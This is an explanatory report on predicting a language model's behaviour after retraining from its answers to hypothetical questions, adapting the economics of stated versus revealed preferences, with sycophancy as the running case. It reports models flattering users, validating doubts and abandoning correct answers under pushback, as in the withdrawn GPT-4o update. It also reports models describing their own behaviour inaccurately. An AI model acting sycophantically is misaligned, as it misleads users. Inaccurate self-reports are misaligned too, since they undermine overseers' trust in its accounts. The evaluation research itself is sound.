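# Predicting a model's behaviour under a training change from its answers to hypothetical questions

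## What is forecast, and from what

Forecasting a language model's behaviour from hypothetical questions means asking the model what it would do in a described situation and using the answer, usually after a correction, to estimate what it will do. Such an estimate is most useful to developers when they are about to change a model. For example, a company may plan to train its assistant to be more agreeable. Users often push back against correct answers, and an agreeable assistant may give way. The company wants to know how often the retrained assistant will do this before it pays for long agentic tests, in which the assistant works through a task over many steps, uses software tools and deals with several parties. Asking the model a question costs almost nothing, while *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes tests of this kind as expensive to construct and difficult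 to measure faithfully.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one word or part of a word at a time, using a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word on billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They then train it further. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-word training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the developer updates the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. This report calls either kind of further training a "training change".

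The agreeable assistant is a realistic case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update's training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Evaluations before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

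In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher produced a similar effect under controlled conditions. They rewrote the assistant's side of real conversations in a warmer tone, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The warm models made 7.43 percentage points more errors on average on factual and medical questions, and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the problem. The company's question would need its own measurement, because a user who pushes back after an answer differs a little from one who states a false belief at the outset. *Is Persona Generalization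 Predictable?* (2026) also notes that fine-tuning on a narrow domain can carry excessive sycophancy into a different one, so a developer can't assume that the problem is limited to the training domain.

### Answers and choices

A *setting* is one decision situation or a family of similar ones. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, each setting is one subject from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many academic fields. The *observed choice* is what the model does in that setting, measured here as the share of trials in which it drops a correct answer after the user objects. The *hypothetical answer* is the rate the model gives when someone describes the situation and asks how often it would drop a correct answer. The reply has no consequences. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, gave a rate of 0%.

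H_j is the hypothetical answer in setting *j*, and Y_j is the observed choice. A further index, *w*, is 0 before the training change and 1 after it. The company can collect H_j(0) from its present assistant in an afternoon, and it can measure Y_j(0) at some expense. It wants to know Y_j(1), the rate at which the retrained assistant will cave in each setting.

Economists have long worked with this pair of quantities, which they call *stated preference* (what people say they would choose) and *revealed preference* (what they choose when the choice is real). *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) developed the method that can be adapted to forecast model behaviour. In one of its running examples, the setting is a snack, the change is in its price, and the observed choice is whether people buy it. In another, the setting is a US state, and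 the change is whether the driver's licence form makes organ donation the default. The method uses each decision problem, rather than each person, as the unit of analysis, so it relates the typical answer about a snack to the share of people who buy it. A rate over many trials of one model fits this scheme well.

Research on language models has adopted both terms. *Mind the Gap* (2026) recounts that early studies relied on survey-style questions, and that more recent ones turned to what models choose in detailed scenarios because stated preferences often diverge from behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses "preference" descriptively, taking no position on whether models have subjective experience, and a forecast needs only this descriptive sense.

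### Three designs that are easy to confuse

"Ask the model" can mean at least three different experiments. They require different amounts of resources, and success in one is only weak evidence that the others would succeed.

**Asking in advance.** The company describes the planned training to its present assistant and asks how often it would give in to pushback afterwards. This takes only a handful of queries and no training, so the company could compare twenty training plans before committing to one. But the assistant has to predict both what the training will do to the weights and what a model with those weights will do under pushback, and an error in either spoils the answer. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried a version of this with three models. They asked each model whether fine-tuning it towards one trait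 would raise, lower or leave unchanged another trait, and the models gave the right direction 60% of the time. Even reliable predictions of direction would not be enough for the company, because "more often" covers both a rise from 5% to 8% and a rise from 5% to 40%.

**Asking the new version.** The company retrains the assistant, puts the hypothetical questions to the new version, and converts the answers into a predicted rate for each setting. The conversion uses a relation fitted on the old version, for which the company has both answers and measured choices. In the simplest case, the relation is a straight line fitted by regression. This method requires a training run, which can be short for a small model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on a single graphics processor took between 28 minutes and about two hours, using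 a method that adjusts only a small add-on to the weights. Retraining a large commercial model takes far more computing. The company avoids long agentic testing of the new version, and this saving grows with the number of candidates. With ten retrained assistants to compare, it could question all ten and run the full tests on only one or two.

The method borrowed from economics is also hardest to justify in this design. In the economists' examples, only the circumstances change. A lower price does not change the shopper, so it is at least plausible that her answers relate to her purchases in the same way at both prices. Training changes the assistant itself, and may shift what it does, what it says it would do, or both by different amounts.

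**Varying only the situation.** The company can also leave the weights alone and change the subject, the wording of the objection, or the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). This requires no training, though someone still has to measure the assistant's choices to check its answers against them. Of the three designs, this one is closest in form to the economic original, and it is a sensible way to test whether a model's answers track its choices at all. But the company learns only about the assistant it already has.

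To learn about the assistant it plans to build, the company would have to use an instruction to be agreeable as a substitute for training to be agreeable. The evidence on that substitution is mixed. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the warmth study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave two of the models a system prompt that asked for warmth. Errors increased, as they had after fine-tuning, but by smaller amounts and less consistently across models and tasks. Hunter and colleagues compared the two methods over 24 traits. The side effects of a system prompt on other traits correlated at 0.58 with those of fine-tuning towards the same trait, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Hunter and colleagues also tested another substitute, placing eight examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt. Its correlation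 was 0.16 on an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.67 on the version of that model without instruction tuning.

The best predictor in that comparison, with a correlation of 0.71, was the side effects measured in other models. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned those models towards the same trait and asked the target model no questions. A forecast of one model's behaviour from the measured behaviour of others is a cross-model baseline. It requires several training runs if nobody has done them already, and very little work if somebody has. Any method that questions the model should be compared with this baseline, because an answer can look like self-knowledge when it only reflects how assistants in general behave.

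### Why a biased answer can still predict

There is little reason to trust a forecast that simply repeats the model's hypothetical answer, such as a forecast of 0% because Llama-3.3-70B answers that it would cave 0% of the time. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that nobody examines a model's internal states during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer who rewards a pleasing self-description has not checked it against anything inside the model. When Blandfort and Pawar compared direct self-reports with measured behaviour across nine evaluations, the average correlation was 0.04.

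People's answers are also unreliable at face value, but they are more helpful because their errors are systematic. People tend to overstate what they would pay, especially for options that seem virtuous. Economists call this gap between answers and real choices *hypothetical bias*. *Information Treatments, Hypotheticals, and Event Studies* reports a related pattern in how consumers' expectations responded to the US Federal Reserve's rate cut of September 2025. Hypothetical scenarios showed effects in the same direction as surveys taken just before and after the announcement, but substantially larger.

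Because the errors are systematic, Bernheim and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices "may be good predictors of actual choices, even if they are bad predictions". A hypothetical choice can differ from the actual one and still help forecast it, as long as the two vary together in a way that an analyst can learn. Similarly, a kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy is usable once the cook knows about the error.

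As an invented example, suppose the present version of the agreeable assistant answers that it would cave 2% of the time on law questions, 5% on chemistry and 10% on history, while tests put the true rates at 14%, 26% and 46%. Every answer is far too low, but all three pairs lie on one line, where the true rate is 6% plus four times the answer. The company then trains the assistant and asks again about law, and the new version answers 8%. Using the line, this converts to a forecast of 38%, which is 24 points above the old version's true rate. Taken at face value, the 8% answer would put the new version below the old version's tested 14%, and comparing the two versions' answers would give a rise of only 6 points.

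The correction works only if the model's answers vary across settings. In the sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject, while its real rate of caving differed from subject to subject. An analyst can correct answers that are too low or too high, but no equation can turn one constant into many different rates.

A correction learned before training must also hold after it, and in the invented example it might not. Suppose the training made the assistant more candid about caving but left its conduct on law questions unchanged, at 14%. The answer would still rise from 2% to 8%, the line would still convert 8% to 38%, and the company would wrongly expect a jump. Training that made the assistant less candid could hide a real jump in the same way. Good agreement in the data already collected does not protect against either error. Experiments with people have a similar problem.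 *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) warns that even where average results do not differ detectably between imaginary and real stakes, a treatment's effect on those results may differ. Bernheim and colleagues do not claim that the relation is stable in general. Their 2021 paper sets out conditions under which it would be, and a later revision presents a basic method that allows hypothetical bias to differ between the treated and untreated states.

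## How the relation is fitted and turned into a forecast

Economists usually see each setting in only one state. A shop sells a given snack at one price, and a US state prints one version of its licence form. Bernheim and colleagues write W_j for the state that holds in setting *j*, so an analyst knows what people chose in that state, Y_j(W_j), but not what they would have chosen in the other. An interviewer, however, can ask hypothetical questions about both states, such as the same snack at both prices. The analyst learns how answers relate to choices where both are available, then uses the remaining answers to fill in the missing choices.

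The idea is older than the 2021 paper. In *Do Hypothetical Choices and Non-Choice Ratings Reveal Preferences?*, Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2013) used measures of people's reactions to an option to estimate how often people choose it, across many decision problems. They aimed to predict choices under policies and other changes that nobody had yet observed.

### The two steps

In step 1, the analyst regresses the observed choice on the answer for the state that holds:

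Y_j = H_j β + ε_j

Here H_j is short for H_j(W_j), and β holds the coefficients to be estimated. H_j includes a constant and one or more answers. With one question per setting, the equation is a straight line, Y_j = a + bH_j + ε_j. Ordinary regression picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors ε_j.

In step 2, the analyst puts the answers for both states through the same equation and subtracts one result from the other. The intercept cancels, which leaves

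forecast effect = (mean H(1) − mean H(0)) β

with both means running over all the settings.

The company with the agreeable assistant has measured only its present version's choices, so W_j is 0 in every setting. Step 1 uses that version's answers and rates, and step 2 adds the new version's answers.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the company wants the assistant to cave less often and trains it on conversations in which an assistant holds its ground. For each of five subjects, the company already has the old version's answer to a hypothetical question and its measured caving rate. It asks the new version the same five questions.

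| Subject (invented data) | Old version's answer | Old version's observed rate | New version's answer | Forecast rate for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Chemistry | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| History | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Economics | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Medicine | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

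To find the slope, the analyst subtracts 0.20 from each old answer and 0.30 from each observed rate. The products of these paired differences add up to 0.052, and the squared differences for the answers add up to 0.065. The slope is 0.052 / 0.065 = 0.8. The intercept is 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the fitted relation is Y = 0.14 + 0.8H. Its predictions each differ from the observed rate by one or two percentage points.

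The mean answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so the forecast falls from 0.30 to 0.22, an effect of −0.08. Someone who took the answers at face value would expect the new version to cave 10% of the time, less than half the forecast rate of 22%.

With only five settings, the estimate is imprecise. The slope has a standard error of about 0.085, and a 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 5 points to a fall of about 11, even if every assumption holds and the answers contain no noise. Bernheim and colleagues derive a fuller variance that also accounts for how the effect might differ in another sample of settings. Both sources of error shrink as the number of settings grows. Running more trials in the same five subjects would make each observed rate more precise, but the company would still have only five points for fitting the line.

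For a single subject, the company can also add the forecast change to the rate it has already measured, instead of reading the new rate off the line. For history, this gives 0.32 − 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.23 rather than 0.21. This method keeps any effect specific to history that the model's answer doesn't reflect, provided the effect persists after the training. Averaged over the five subjects, the two methods give the same forecast.

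### The assumptions

Bernheim and colleagues show that, under a few conditions, the estimate approaches the true average effect as the number of settings grows. Below, E(A | B) means the expected value of A given B.

The condition that matters most to the company is *invariance*:

E(Y_j(0) | H_j(0) = h) = E(Y_j(1) | H_j(1) = h)

The forecast assumes that an answer of *h* goes with the same expected choice before and after training. If the old version caves 22% of the time, on average, in subjects where it answers 10%, the new version must also average 22% in subjects where it gives that answer. Training may change the answers and choices in any subject, but the fitted line relating them must stay the same. The company can't test this assumption without measuring the new version's choices, and the assumption can fail if training changes how the model describes itself.

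Under the assumption of *state-specific answers*, only the answer for a given state helps to predict the choice in that state:

E(Y_j(1) | H_j(1) = h₁, H_j(0) = h₀) = E(Y_j(1) | H_j(1) = h₁)

The same holds for Y_j(0), with the roles exchanged. Once the company knows what the new version answers about chemistry, the old version's answer should add nothing to the forecast. This would fail if training taught the assistant to reply "5%" to every such question, because only the old answers would then carry information about which subjects are weak spots.

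*Linearity* means that expected choices are a weighted sum of the answers. Bernheim and colleagues first state it loosely, with separate weights for each state and each answer:

E(Y_j(0) | H_j(1) = h₁, H_j(0) = h₀) = h₁β₀₁ + h₀β₀₀

E(Y_j(1) | H_j(1) = h₁, H_j(0) = h₀) = h₁β₁₁ + h₀β₁₀

State-specific answers remove the cross terms, because neither answer matters any longer for the other version's choice. Invariance then makes β₀₀ equal to β₁₁, leaving a single β that the company can estimate from the old version alone and apply to the new one.

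A straight line is only an approximation, and if extended far enough it gives impossible rates. In the earlier invented example, where the true rate was 6% plus four times the answer, the line exceeds 100% when the answer is above 23.5%. The general form of the method allows any function of the answers in place of H_jβ, so an analyst could use a curve that stays between 0 and 100%.

*Overlap* protects against guessing at parts of the relation that nobody has seen. Bernheim and colleagues define it through the probability of treatment. For every answer *h* that occurs in either state, and for some fixed margin η above zero, at least one of these must hold:

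Pr(W_j = 1 | H_j(0) = h) < 1 − η, or Pr(W_j = 1 | H_j(1) = h) > η

Every answer that the analyst wants to convert into a choice must also occur in settings where the choice was measured. If the company has measured only the old version's choices, each answer from the new version must match one that the old version gave in some setting. The invented data meet this requirement, because the new answers run from 0.05 to 0.17 and the old ones from 0.05 to 0.35. If training pushed the answers down to 0.01, the forecast would depend on the line continuing straight below 0.05. The company could look for a bend between 0.05 and 0.35, but finding none would not rule out a bend below 0.05. In the snack experiment, the relation for one measure of willingness to pay bent outside the range that the low-price data covered.

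The last condition, *unconfoundedness*, matters when some settings are in one state and some in the other:

W_j ⊥ Y_j(0) | H_j(0) and W_j ⊥ Y_j(1) | H_j(1)

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of". Among settings with the same answer, the choice people would make must be unrelated to which settings received the treatment. For example, shops may put high prices on popular snacks, so a simple comparison of expensive and cheap snacks would understate how much a higher price discourages buyers. If the answers capture popularity, comparing snacks with equal answers removes the problem. For the company, this condition holds trivially because every observed choice comes from one version. It could fail if the company used several versions and had assigned them to subjects according to how badly each subject had gone.

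### Why an untried change is possible, and a regular bias harmless

An ordinary regression estimates a treatment's effect by comparing treated and untreated cases, so it can't estimate the effect of a treatment that hasn't been applied. Bernheim and colleagues leave the treatment out of their equation, which relates choices only to answers. They justify this with a simple model in which outside circumstances produce motivations, and motivations produce choices. For example, a higher price leads people to buy a snack less often by making it less appealing. They write that "new treatments do not ordinarily create new motivations".

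An analyst who has only seen snacks sold at 25 cents can therefore still estimate sales at 75 cents. If people react to a favourite chocolate bar at 75 cents as they do to a dull cracker at 25 cents, the cracker's sales indicate how often they would buy the bar.

In the invented table, the new version's answer for history (0.09) is likewise close to the old version's answer for chemistry (0.10). The old version caved on 20% of chemistry trials, and the forecast for the new version on history is 21%. The forecast uses differences between subjects in place of the missing difference between versions.

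Suppose a person's answer H is a biased version of a true inclination M, so that H = g(M), where *g* always rises when M rises. Each value of H then corresponds to exactly one value of M, so conditioning on H groups settings in the same way as conditioning on M. This holds even if the bias is large and *g* is unknown.

In the invented example, if every answer from both versions were 0.05 higher, the regression would give Y = 0.10 + 0.8H. The new mean answer would be 0.15, and the forecast would still be 0.22. If every answer were instead halved, the slope would double to 1.6, the new mean answer would be 0.05, and the forecast would again be 0.22.

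A distortion that appears in only one state does affect the forecast. If the training lowers the new version's answers by an extra 0.05 without changing its behaviour, the forecast drops by 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 points. In general, a shift of δ in one version's answers moves the forecast by β times δ, so a steep line magnifies the shift. On the earlier line with a slope of four, the same 0.05 would lower the forecast by 20 points.

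### The symbols applied to a language model

Bernheim and colleagues separate the people who choose, indexed *i*, from the people who answer the hypothetical questions, indexed *k*. They also separate the stable features of a setting, some recorded (X_j) and some not (η_j), from the temporary conditions (ξ_ij) under which each choice happens.

| Symbol | Snack example | Language model |
|---|---|---|
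| *j* | a snack | a subject, or another family of similar situations |
| *i* | a shopper | one test conversation in which a user objects to a correct answer |
| *k* | a survey respondent | one separate conversation in which the model answers the hypothetical question |
| *w* | low or high price | before or after the training change |
| W_j | the price the shop charged | the version whose choices the company measured in that setting |
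| Y_j(w) | share of shoppers who buy | share of test conversations in which version *w* caves |
| H_j(w) | typical answer at that price | version *w*'s answer, averaged over many conversations |
| X_j | sugar content, weight | subject, length of the question |
| η_j | how appetising it looks | how persuasive the objection reads |
| ξ_ij | how hungry the shopper is | the particular exam question, and chance in the model's sampling |
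| ε_j | how far the actual day's sales depart from typical ones | how far the test rate departs from the typical rate |
| β | relation fitted on observed sales | relation fitted on the measured version |

The unrecorded features η_j explain why the wording of the question matters. The method assumes that respondents can perceive what the analyst can't put into numbers, as they do when they see a picture of a chocolate bar. A company can approximate this by showing the model the actual exam question and the actual objection, instead of a summary such as "a user disagrees with you". Bernheim and colleagues consider the method less suitable for decisions that are hard to depict in full, such as buying a car, which can involve test drives and talks with friends. Long agentic tests are also hard to depict in full, because the situation at step forty depends on what the model did in the previous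 thirty-nine steps.

The obvious respondent for each version of the model is that version itself, so the old version gives H_j(0) and the new version gives H_j(1). Bernheim and colleagues want respondents who resemble the decision makers but are not the same people, and two conversations with the same weights fit that description better than any two groups of shoppers. But in the snack experiment one group of respondents judged both prices, whereas here the training replaces the respondent along with the decision maker.

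The company could hold the respondent fixed by asking the old version both sets of questions in advance. The old version would describe itself as it is in one set and as it imagines it would be after retraining in the other. Bernheim and colleagues warn of errors that affect only one side of such a comparison. A respondent who knows the actual state may keep its answers too close to that state and underestimate the effect of a change. The question may also draw more attention to the change than it would get in real life, as when an interviewer asks how much someone would buy if the sales tax were a given percentage. An unrelated model could also serve as the fixed respondent, but someone would have to describe the new version to it, and little is known about that version before testing.

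It is safer to fit the line across situations within one model than to pool many models with one setting each, which would be a poor use of the method. Bernheim and colleagues advise against applications in which each setting is a different individual, because there is then little reason to expect the same relation between motivation and action across settings.

Answers and choices should come from separate conversations, because a language model reads the whole conversation before each reply. If it has just given in to an objection and is then asked how often it gives in, its answer can simply describe that conversation. The regression would then show a tight fit that did not reflect any general link between answers and behaviour. The new version would have no test conversations to read back, so the fitted line would not apply to its answers. If the question comes first, a model that has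 just answered that it never gives in may hold firm to stay consistent. Economists use separate groups of people for the same reasons. With a model, a new conversation each time is enough, provided any memory feature is off, because ordinary use does not change the weights.

Each setting also needs many answers, because chance variation in the answers flattens the fitted line, while chance variation in the observed rates only makes it less precise. Suppose the five old answers in the table were the true averages and a single reply typically missed its average by 0.05. A line fitted to single replies would then have an expected slope of about 0.67 instead of 0.8. Averaging 25 replies per subject would shrink the typical miss to 0.01 and bring the expected slope back to about 0.79.

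When collecting more replies is too expensive, Bernheim and colleagues split the answers at random into two halves. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so covariance between the halves reflects real variation between settings. With a single question, the corrected slope is the covariance of the observed rates with one half, divided by the covariance between the halves. They then swap the halves and average the two slopes. They repeat this for eleven random splits and take the median.

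They combine this correction with a filter on respondents. For each respondent and setting, they correlate the person's answers with real choices in all the other settings, and drop the answer for that setting if the correlation is below a threshold. Leaving that setting out prevents the filter from selecting answers merely because they fit there. For a model, the company could treat different wordings of the question as different respondents and drop the wordings whose answers don't track the model's behaviour.

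### Using many questions at once

One question may not capture everything that affects a choice. In the snack experiment, some groups said whether they would buy each item, while others estimated how likely they were to buy it or predicted what their peers would do. Other groups rated temptation, health benefits, social approval, and their own inclination to overstate a purchase. A company could ask its assistant how convincing each objection is, how much the user would like it to agree, and what a typical assistant would do. Adding squares and products of these answers allows the fitted relation to be curved and to include answers that matter only in combination. Bernheim and colleagues call the extended list Z_j(w). It can easily contain more variables than there are settings, in which case ordinary regression has no unique solution.

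They turn to LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. It minimises

Σ (Y_j − Z_jβ)² + λ Σ |β_m|

where the second sum adds the absolute sizes of all the coefficients. The penalty shrinks them and sets many to exactly zero. The analyst chooses λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest.

The shrinkage can bias the forecast. If the answer about the user's wishes varies little across subjects in the old version, LASSO may drop it, since doing so barely worsens the fit. If the training then changes that answer a lot in every subject, the forecast will not reflect the change.

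*Approximate residual balancing*, a technique from Athey, Imbens and Wager, adds a correction. The analyst chooses weights for the observed settings so that the weighted average of Z is close to mean Z(1), the average profile of answers after the change. A second set of weights is chosen in the same way for mean Z(0). Each set must sum to one, and each weight must be between zero and J^(−2/3), where J is the number of settings. With 100 settings, the maximum weight is about 4.6%, so at least 22 settings must have non-zero weight. Within these limits, the analyst minimises a combination of the sum of the squared weights and the largest squared gap between the weighted average and its target on any one variable. The two count equally by default.

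The final estimate is

(mean Z(1) − mean Z(0)) β̂ + Σ (γᵗ_j − γᶜ_j)(Y_j − Z_jβ̂)

where β̂ is the LASSO estimate, γᵗ holds the weights that imitate the treated profile, and γᶜ holds those that imitate the untreated one. The first term is the old step 2. The second uses the errors that LASSO made. Suppose, to invent a case, that the settings resembling the new version's profile had real rates 3 points above the LASSO prediction, on average, and those resembling the old profile had rates 1 point above it. LASSO has then understated the new version's rate by 2 points more than the old version's, and the correction adds 2 points to the forecast effect.

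This version can handle more complicated biases than a single line can, and it has simple standard errors. But it requires overlap as a formal condition, and only a limited number of the variables may matter much. It also needs far more settings than the five in the invented example. To check whether the questions miss an important motivation, Bernheim and colleagues suggest adding the questions one at a time, starting with those that seem most relevant, and seeing whether the estimated effect changes. They have released an R package, hypeRest, for their estimators.

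### What changed after 2021

The method in the 2021 paper can't correct a bias that affects the two states differently. Bernheim and colleagues have since revised the work, and the emphasis of their abstracts has changed. The 2021 abstract covers treatments without helpful natural experiments and treatments nobody has tried yet. The abstract listed in August 2025 leads with recovering effects when the treatment does not vary in the sample, and they claim the same advantages only in "some environments" where people choose the treatment for reasons related to its outcome. In the newest abstract, they describe a basic method that accounts for hypothetical bias varying across treatment states and still applies when real choices show little or no variation in treatment. They add variants for cases in which someone selected the treatment and the basic method's conditions fail.

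The company's problem is therefore more central to the revised work than it was in 2021. But a bias that varies across states can mean two different things, and only one of them can be learned from the old version's choices.

The size of the bias may depend on the answer. In the invented example, the gap between the real rate and the answer is 0.14 − 0.2H. It averages 10 percentage points for the old version, whose mean answer is 0.20, and 12 for the new version, whose mean answer is 0.10. One line describes both versions despite this difference in bias, and the 2021 equation already covers such a difference.

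Alternatively, the two versions may give the same answer but behave differently. If both answer 10%, but the old one caves 22% of the time and the new one 35%, no analysis of the old version's choices could reveal the gap. Any method that works without treated choices has to assume that such gaps are absent or limited. The direct remedy is to measure the new version in a few settings. If its real rates in three subjects were on average 6 points above the line, the company could raise the whole forecast by 6 points. With only three subjects, that correction would be rough.

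### Using answers to sort people instead

In *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, Meango, Henry and colleagues (2025) use stated choices differently. They study retirement with data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of older people. Two employees may have the same age, salary and job title but differ in how much they want to stop working, which no data set records. If people who most want to stop working also tend to choose employers with early pensions, a comparison of pension plans will mix the effect of the plan with the effect of that wish.

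Meango and colleagues use what people say they would do in hypothetical scenarios to recover this hidden difference. An analyst can then compare the actual choices of people who gave similar answers but face different circumstances. Because the answers are used to group comparable people, the analyst doesn't need a fixed equation to convert stated choices into real ones. The approach does depend on the hidden differences recovered from the answers being the main source of bias, as *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) states.

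Sometimes the stated choices come from one group of people and the actual choices from another, so the analyst can't pair each person's answer with their choice. For this case, Meango and colleagues derive bounds on the effect instead of a single estimate. For example, if 60% of one sample say they would retire at 62 and 70% of a comparable sample do, the share who would both say it and do it could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

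For language models, this approach suits a developer who already has many trained models. If the developer gave anti-sycophancy training only to the models that seemed most sycophantic, a plain comparison of trained and untrained models would make the training look less effective than it was. If the developer had asked every model the same hypothetical questions before any of them had this training, it could compare trained and untrained models that had started with similar answers. The comparison needs measured choices from models that have had the training, so it can't forecast the effect of a training change that nobody has made.

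## How well the method forecast people's choices

Bernheim and colleagues tried the method on snacks in a laboratory and on small loans on a fundraising website. In each case they also ran an experiment that measured the true effect of the change, so they could check the forecasts. The snack study is closer to the company's problem because, in one part of it, the analyst has to forecast purchases at a price for which there is no data on real purchases.

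### Snacks at two prices

Between 2010 and 2012, Bernheim and colleagues invited 365 people to a laboratory at Stanford University in the middle of the afternoon, when people are usually hungry. Participants spent about half an hour at a computer judging 189 foods, including sweets, crisps, fruit, cereal and soup. They then waited another half hour, with instructions to eat nothing except a snack from the experiment.

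Each food appeared at $0.25 and at $0.75, which made 378 decisions. One group of about 30 people made real choices, because the experimenters picked one of the 378 decisions at random and carried it out. Other groups, mostly of similar size, said what they would buy or rated the foods, and their answers had no consequences. Each person belonged to only one group.

People seem to have treated their choices as real even when the chance of a choice being carried out was only 1 in 378. Purchases did not change significantly when the experimenters raised the chance to one in five. People in the real-choice group also bought less often than the hypothetical group said they would, and reacted less to the price.

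On average, 28% of people bought a snack at the lower price and 20% at the higher one. The higher price reduced the share who bought one by 7.5 percentage points before rounding, with a standard error of 0.4.

The hypothetical answers overstated both how often people would buy and how much price mattered. Averaged over both prices, people said they would buy 31% of the time, while people making real choices bought 24% of the time. Taken at face value, the answers gave a price effect of −15.9 points, more than twice the true effect of −7.5. That is an error of 8.4 points, larger than the 7.5-point error from assuming that price made no difference. In their 2013 paper on the same experiment, Bernheim and colleagues likewise reported that taking answers at face value forecast purchases worse than assuming no change.

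The same answers did much better as predictors. To imitate ordinary shop data, Bernheim and colleagues kept the real purchases at only one price for each food, making the higher price more likely for foods that people had said they would pay more for. They repeated this with 10,001 random draws. Comparing foods at the higher price with foods at the lower price typically gave an effect of only −2.5 points, because the popular foods tended to have the higher price. Adjusting for weight and nutrients changed this to about −3 points, and the fitted relation between stated and real purchases gave −7.9 points.

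The line can be reconstructed from the averages. People said they would buy 31% of the time on average, and the higher price lowered that rate by 15.9 points, which implies stated rates of about 39% at the lower price and 23% at the higher one. The slope was about 0.5 (7.9 divided by 15.9), so the line was roughly half the stated rate plus 8.5 points. This converts 39% to 28% and 23% to 20%, which are the real rates.

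One line was enough for both prices, as invariance requires. The experimenters had real choices at both prices, so they could check this directly by fitting a separate line at each. They could not reject the hypothesis that the two lines were the same (p = 0.58, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time).

Across all combinations of food and price, stated and real purchase rates had a correlation of 0.75. This is high partly because some foods are popular at any price. Across foods, the stated and real changes in purchase rate between the two prices had a correlation of only 0.44. The square of this is 0.19, so the stated changes account for about a fifth of the variation in the real ones. Even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below 1, because each real rate comes from only about 30 people.

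The lower figure matters to anyone forecasting a change in one particular setting. An assistant could correctly report, both before and after training, that it caves more often in history than in law. Its answers would then correlate highly with how often it caves in each subject, but they might not show which subjects the training had made worse. The average effect is easier to forecast because errors for individual foods largely cancel out as long as the overall relation is stable.

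Although stated changes captured only a fifth of the variation, they helped in setting prices. Bernheim and colleagues simulated a shopkeeper who knew how much of each food sold at one price and had to choose which price to charge for it. The shopkeeper made more profit using forecasts from stated purchases and physical characteristics than using any of three conventional methods that relied on physical characteristics alone.

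### Asking a better question

Economists have often tried to remove hypothetical bias by changing the question, which would make a fitted relation unnecessary if it worked. Bernheim and colleagues tested four well-known alternatives to the plain question, each on a separate group. They gave the first group a "cheap talk" script, which urges people to take the hypothetical choice as seriously as a real one. They asked the second group how likely they were to buy, and counted only "very likely" as a purchase. They asked the third group the same question about peers of the same gender, since people may be more honest about others than about themselves. They asked the last group for the most they would pay, and counted answers at or above the price as purchases.

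The true effect was −7.5 points.

| Question | Effect at face value | Effect when used as a predictor | Correlation with real choices, levels | Correlation with real choices, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you buy it? | −15.9 | −7.9 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| The same, with a cheap talk script | −18.8 | −8.3 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| How likely are you to buy it? | −12.9 | −6.3 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| How likely are your peers to buy it? | −9.1 | −4.7 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
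| What is the most you would pay? | −26.6 | −9.1 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Two of the four alternatives made the error larger when answers were taken at face value. The question about peers came closest to the true effect, but Bernheim and colleagues think this was accidental. Its answers correlated less with real choices than answers to the plain question did, and random answers pull the averages for the two prices together, which makes any effect look smaller. The result also depended on counting only the highest point on the scale as a purchase, since other cut-offs gave worse estimates. An analyst who did not already know the true effect would have had no reason to choose this version.

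When the analysts used the answers as predictors, the question about peers gave the least accurate estimate of the five. The plain question gave the best estimate, although only the cheap talk script and the question about payment had a larger bias in effect. So for the company, a prompt that gets the assistant to admit to a believable rate of caving is not necessarily the one whose answers best track its behaviour.

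Using several questions together also worked. Bernheim and colleagues tried five combinations of answers and other variables, leaving out the question about payment, which had determined the simulated prices. The estimates ranged from −7.1 to −8.1 points.

### A price with no sales data

The simulated shop still sold some foods at each price. In a harder test, Bernheim and colleagues hid every real purchase at one of the two prices, which put the analyst in the company's position.

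The method worked well when the analyst could see purchases only at $0.75. The estimated effect was −8.2 points using the plain question, −7.8 using the question about payment, and between −7.7 and −9.3 using five combinations of several predictors.

The results were much less consistent when the analyst could see purchases only at $0.25. The estimate from the plain question was still accurate, at −8.4. But the question about payment gave −14.7, almost twice the true effect and close to the plain question's face-value estimate. Four of the five combinations gave estimates between −11.6 and −14.0. The fifth gave −7.3, but its standard error was about 3 points, so it may have been close to the true effect by luck.

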